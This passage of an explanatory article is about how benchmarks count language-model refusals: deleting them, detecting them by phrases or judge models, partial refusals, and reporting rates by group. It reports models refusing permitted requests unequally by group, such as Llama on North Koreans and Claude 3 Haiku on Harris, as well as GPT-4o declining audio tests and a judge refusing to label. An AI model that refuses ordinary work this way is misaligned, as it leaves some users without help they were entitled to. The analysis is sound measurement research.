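The cause of the gap is uncertain. Kashif and colleagues point out that prompts about North Koreans may trigger caution about international sanctions, which would differ from prejudice against a nationality.

### What happened when the refusals went back in

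The researchers looked for bias with seven tools: two word lists, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. Each tool assessed one reply at a time. The researchers divided the average result for North Koreans by the average for Americans, so a ratio above 1 means the tool found more bias in the replies about North Koreans.

In the first set, the ratio for a word list called Bias-Lexicon fell from 2.16 with refusals deleted to 1.95 with them included. Including refusals therefore made the group that Llama refused more often look less badly treated.

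Simple arithmetic explains the fall. A reply such as "I can't assist with that request" usually contains no word on the list, so it scores zero. Adding zeros lowers both averages, but it lowers the average for North Koreans more because they had more refusals. Across all three models, 137 of the 180 replies about North Koreans were answers, compared with 160 of the 180 about Americans. If every refusal scored exactly zero, the new ratio would be

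2.16 × (137 / 180) / (160 / 180) = 1.85

The actual figure is a little higher, presumably because one refusal contained a listed word. For the second set, the same calculation predicts a fall from 0.98 to 0.81, which matches the published result.

The ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03 with Llama as the judge and from 4.96 to 3.78 with Mistral. The other two judges, both versions of Google's Gemma, flagged most replies of every kind, so their ratios stayed near 1.

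The ratio for the second word list, HurtLex, rose from 0.79 to 1.18 because the program had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can" as a hurtful word. Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77, so the rise did not show that HurtLex had detected the problem.

A tool that reads one reply at a time can't detect this kind of unequal treatment. If Llama gives the same one-line refusal to a prompt about an American and a prompt about a North Korean, neither reply shows how often the model refuses prompts about the other group. The Llama judge did criticise 10 of the 154 refusals as unequal service, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. A more accurate judge would have the same limitation, as would all seven tools combined.

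HurtLex's accidental success suggests, however, that a tool that marks every refusal, as an ordinary refusal detector does, would reveal the gap once someone compared the totals for each group. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the refusal rate for each group and the bias found in the completed answers.

### How researchers detect refusals

Kashif and colleagues flagged any reply that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was under 50 characters. They then checked all 67 flagged replies in the first set by hand and found that 63 were refusals. The other four were long answers that used one of the phrases partway through. All four concerned North Koreans, and two came from Llama, so without the check Llama's refusal ratio would have been 2.25 instead of 2.15.

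The error in the second set was much larger because the original search missed curly apostrophes, which computers store as a different character from straight ones. It overlooked 20 refusals in which Llama had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe. All 20 were about North Koreans, so the search counted 38 refusals for that group instead of 58. The American count stayed at 33, so the ratio of North Korean to American refusals came out as 1.15 instead of 1.76. The researchers noticed this and converted all the apostrophes to one form.

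The faulty search missed 20 of the 91 refusals, so its recall was only 78 percent. Reading the 71 replies it flagged would not have exposed this error, because they were apparently all refusals. Estimating recall requires reading a random sample of the replies that the search did not flag. Kashif and colleagues didn't do that, although they searched those replies for other refusal wordings and found none.

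In fact-checking, both parts of the rule would treat valid answers as refusals. The length limit would delete the verdict "False", which has five characters. Kashif and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by applying the limit to the models' explanations but not to their one-digit ratings. The phrase search would flag "I can't find any record of this speech, and the quotation is invented", which is a valid debunk.

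Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90 percent of refusals from early 2024 models, but in at most 4 percent of those from early 2026 models. Across all 16 models in their study, about a tenth of refusals contained no direct statement that the model wouldn't do the task.

A second model can judge whether a reply is a refusal, often more accurately than phrase matching. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares both methods with human labels on replies to XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts. A classifier trained to recognise refusals agreed with the human consensus on 96.3 percent of replies, compared with 90.0 percent for phrase matching.

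However, the better method can depend on the task. In their study of GPT-4o's voice mode, Lin and colleagues detected refusals by searching replies for words such as "sorry" and by using Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. On one set of 10,000 audio questions, the search counted 0.76 percent of replies as refusals and the judge 1.38 percent. When the researchers read replies from other tests, they found that the judge had misclassified many speech recognition results and had mistaken some correct translations of song lyrics for refusals. But on two tasks about the quality of singing, the judge correctly caught refusals that the search missed, because GPT-4o sometimes wrote out the lyrics instead of doing the task and didn't apologise.

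Lin and colleagues first noticed the refusals because of implausibly low scores, which are a useful check on any refusal detector. On three two-choice tests of whether audio was fake, GPT-4o refused nearly every question and scored between 0 and 1.57 percent, while guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

The instructions given to a judge also affect which replies count as refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tests how models change the opinions in posts they edit. It used Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether each reply could itself be a social media post. A moralising post counted as an edit, while a message telling the user why the model wouldn't comply counted as a refusal. Empty or garbled replies also counted as refusals, so the category includes technical failures.

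The researchers ran this judge twice on each reply and recorded a refusal if it answered "yes" either time. This catches more refusals than a single run would, but also raises more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of good edits on each run, and the runs were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 2 percent. On the task of improving posts, the reported refusal rate was 0.45 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 8.89 percent for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Luna's rate is so low that a few false alarms could account for much of it.

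Judges can refuse too. Li and colleagues could not classify 0.5 percent of their replies because GPT-5.5, their judge, declined to label the content.

### Partial refusals

Researchers use "partial refusal" and similar terms for at least two kinds of reply. In Li and colleagues' scheme, such a reply completes only part of the task. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) counts a reply as a partial refusal if it does the task but adds a disclaimer or an ethical objection. A complete verdict followed by a warning about misinformation would therefore be full compliance in the first study and a partial refusal in the second.

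A fact-checking benchmark should record missing content and added disclaimers separately, since a missing verdict does more damage than an unnecessary warning. Missing content is also harder to detect. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about political figures and distinguished open refusals from replies that left out or played down important facts. Searching for refusal phrases cannot find such omissions, because finding them requires a list of what the reply should have contained.

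Automatic labels for partial refusals are still poor. Khorramrouz and Levy compared theirs with human labels and obtained an F1 score of 98.4 for full refusals but only 55.9 for partial ones. The labelling models often classified full compliance as partial refusal. It therefore seems necessary to label at least a large sample by hand before comparing models on partial refusal.

Deleting full refusals can distort a count of partial ones, such as the disclaimers in Kashif and colleagues' first set. Of the answers that remained, 28 of 160 about Americans (18 percent) began with a disclaimer that the model was an AI, against 8 of 137 about North Koreans (6 percent). Much of this gap arose because Llama, which produced most of the disclaimers, had refused so many North Korean prompts that few of its answers remained. Llama's remaining answers included disclaimers at similar rates for both groups,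 in 18 of 40 about Americans and 7 of 17 about North Koreans.

### Refusals in a study of the 2024 election

A similar selection effect can occur when researchers leave out whole models. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) took the replies in which models predicted what share of voters would view Kamala Harris and Donald Trump favourably, and compared these predictions with five opinion polls.

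Every model in the comparison overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls. The errors for Trump were smaller and went in both directions.

The comparison included only models that gave usable percentages. Parikh and colleagues excluded GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and a Google search baseline for both candidates, and Claude 3 Haiku for Harris alone. Haiku often declined the Harris question, with the stated aim to "avoid making partisan predictions", but answered the same question about Trump.

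This difference could reflect the models' release dates rather than a political preference. The models all came out before July 2024, while Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate, so Haiku may have treated an exit poll about Harris as more hypothetical than one about Trump. Parikh and colleagues don't report how often each excluded model refused, and they group models that refused with models whose answers were too unstructured to convert into percentages.

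They warn that the remaining models may be the ones most willing to make confident forecasts, which could make language models look more overconfident than they are. The finding that every model overestimated Harris is particularly vulnerable, because a single cautious forecast from an excluded model could have overturned it. Excluding Haiku is less likely to have affected the finding that predictions varied more between models for Harris than for Trump, since adding another model could only widen the range for Harris or leave it unchanged.

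Cen and colleagues also asked which candidate was the most trustworthy, divisive, weak and so on. They had GPT-4o mini rate how well each reply matched five options: Trump, Harris, Biden, other and unsure. For their main chart, they removed "other" and "unsure" and rescaled the rest to add up to 100. Those two options had accounted for more than 40 percent of the total on every trait, so a candidate with 50 points on the chart had fewer than about 30 before the rescaling. The researchers also published the removed share.

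Refusals can make a model appear to hold different views in different languages if readers see only its answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tests models on Swiss referendums in several languages. Mistral refused 42 percent of the brief questions in Romansh, a minority language, which inflated its share of "yes" votes in that language.

Extra context had opposite effects on two other providers' models. Gemini refused 98 percent of the brief German questions but only 13 percent when the prompt included the full context. Grok refused more often in German and French when the prompts were longer. An overall refusal rate for either model would depend heavily on how the researchers wrote their prompts.

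### What a misinformation benchmark should report

A benchmark can report both accuracy and coverage and still miss unequal treatment. Suppose a model checks 200 claims by politicians from each of two parties, and 80 percent of its verdicts are right for both:

| | Party A | Party B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Refused | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 70 (17.5%) |
| Correct verdicts | 152 | 112 | 264 |
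| Answered-only score | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last column does not show that the model is much less useful for checking Party B. Benchmark results need to include the refusal rate for each party, and for each language, country and topic.

Evidence from other fields suggests that these breakdowns are useful. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, reports that GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of 3,600 questions in nine languages, or about 16 questions, and 14 of those were in Swahili and Zulu. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* finds that every model it tested refused more political questions in Chinese than in English, although the differences between models from China and other models were larger.

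Refusal rates also vary by task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that models assigned various personas wrongly refused 14.7 percent of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, but only 1.4 percent of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. A benchmark like M4FC, which has six tasks, should therefore report a refusal rate for each.

Refusal rates may differ between two parties or countries even if the model treats them the same, because the claims about one may be more violent or more recent. Khorramrouz and Levy controlled for this by changing only the group named in each of 800 prompts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused to write hateful text about Jews and Muslims more often than about Taoists, so unequal refusal also occurs in commercial models. Changing a name in a factual claim may change whether the claim is true, which would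 invalidate a test of verdicts. The method would work better for requests to extract a claim or to suggest why someone shared it.

Breaking refusal rates down by group, such as language, also requires many claims. A benchmark would need about 430 claims per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 5 and 10 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. With 50 claims per language, those rates would mean two or three refusals in one language and five in another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers should publish counts along with percentages so that readers can judge how reliable such differences are.

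For each group, the report should separate full refusals, incomplete answers, complete answers with disclaimers, abstentions and provider blocks. It should also describe the detection method and how well that method performed on samples of flagged and unflagged replies. A benchmark with harmful requests also needs harmless ones on the same subject for comparison. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) included both, and found that models which refused malicious election requests generally refused some harmless ones too.

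### When dropping refusals is defensible

Removing refusals is reasonable when the goal is to measure the quality of the answers a model does give. A refusal contains no verdict to mark or opinion to measure, and scoring it with a tool can produce nonsense, as the word "can" did in HurtLex.

The study of edited posts mostly fits this description, because a refused edit leaves no edited post to measure. If users published their original posts after a refusal, the model would not have shifted the opinion in those posts. Counting them as zero would reduce the average shift by a negligible 0.45 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and by about 9 percent for gpt-oss-20b. But the refusals mainly concerned offensive texts. If most of those texts took the same side on a topic, removing them could also unbalance the comparison between sides. The published refusal rates don't show whether this happened.

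An answered-only score also suits a newsroom where people check the claims the model leaves undecided, if they know how many to expect. But it can't show whether a model treats two groups equally. Llama's two remaining answers about North Koreans in the second set might both be fair, but the other 58 people in those prompts would still have received no help.
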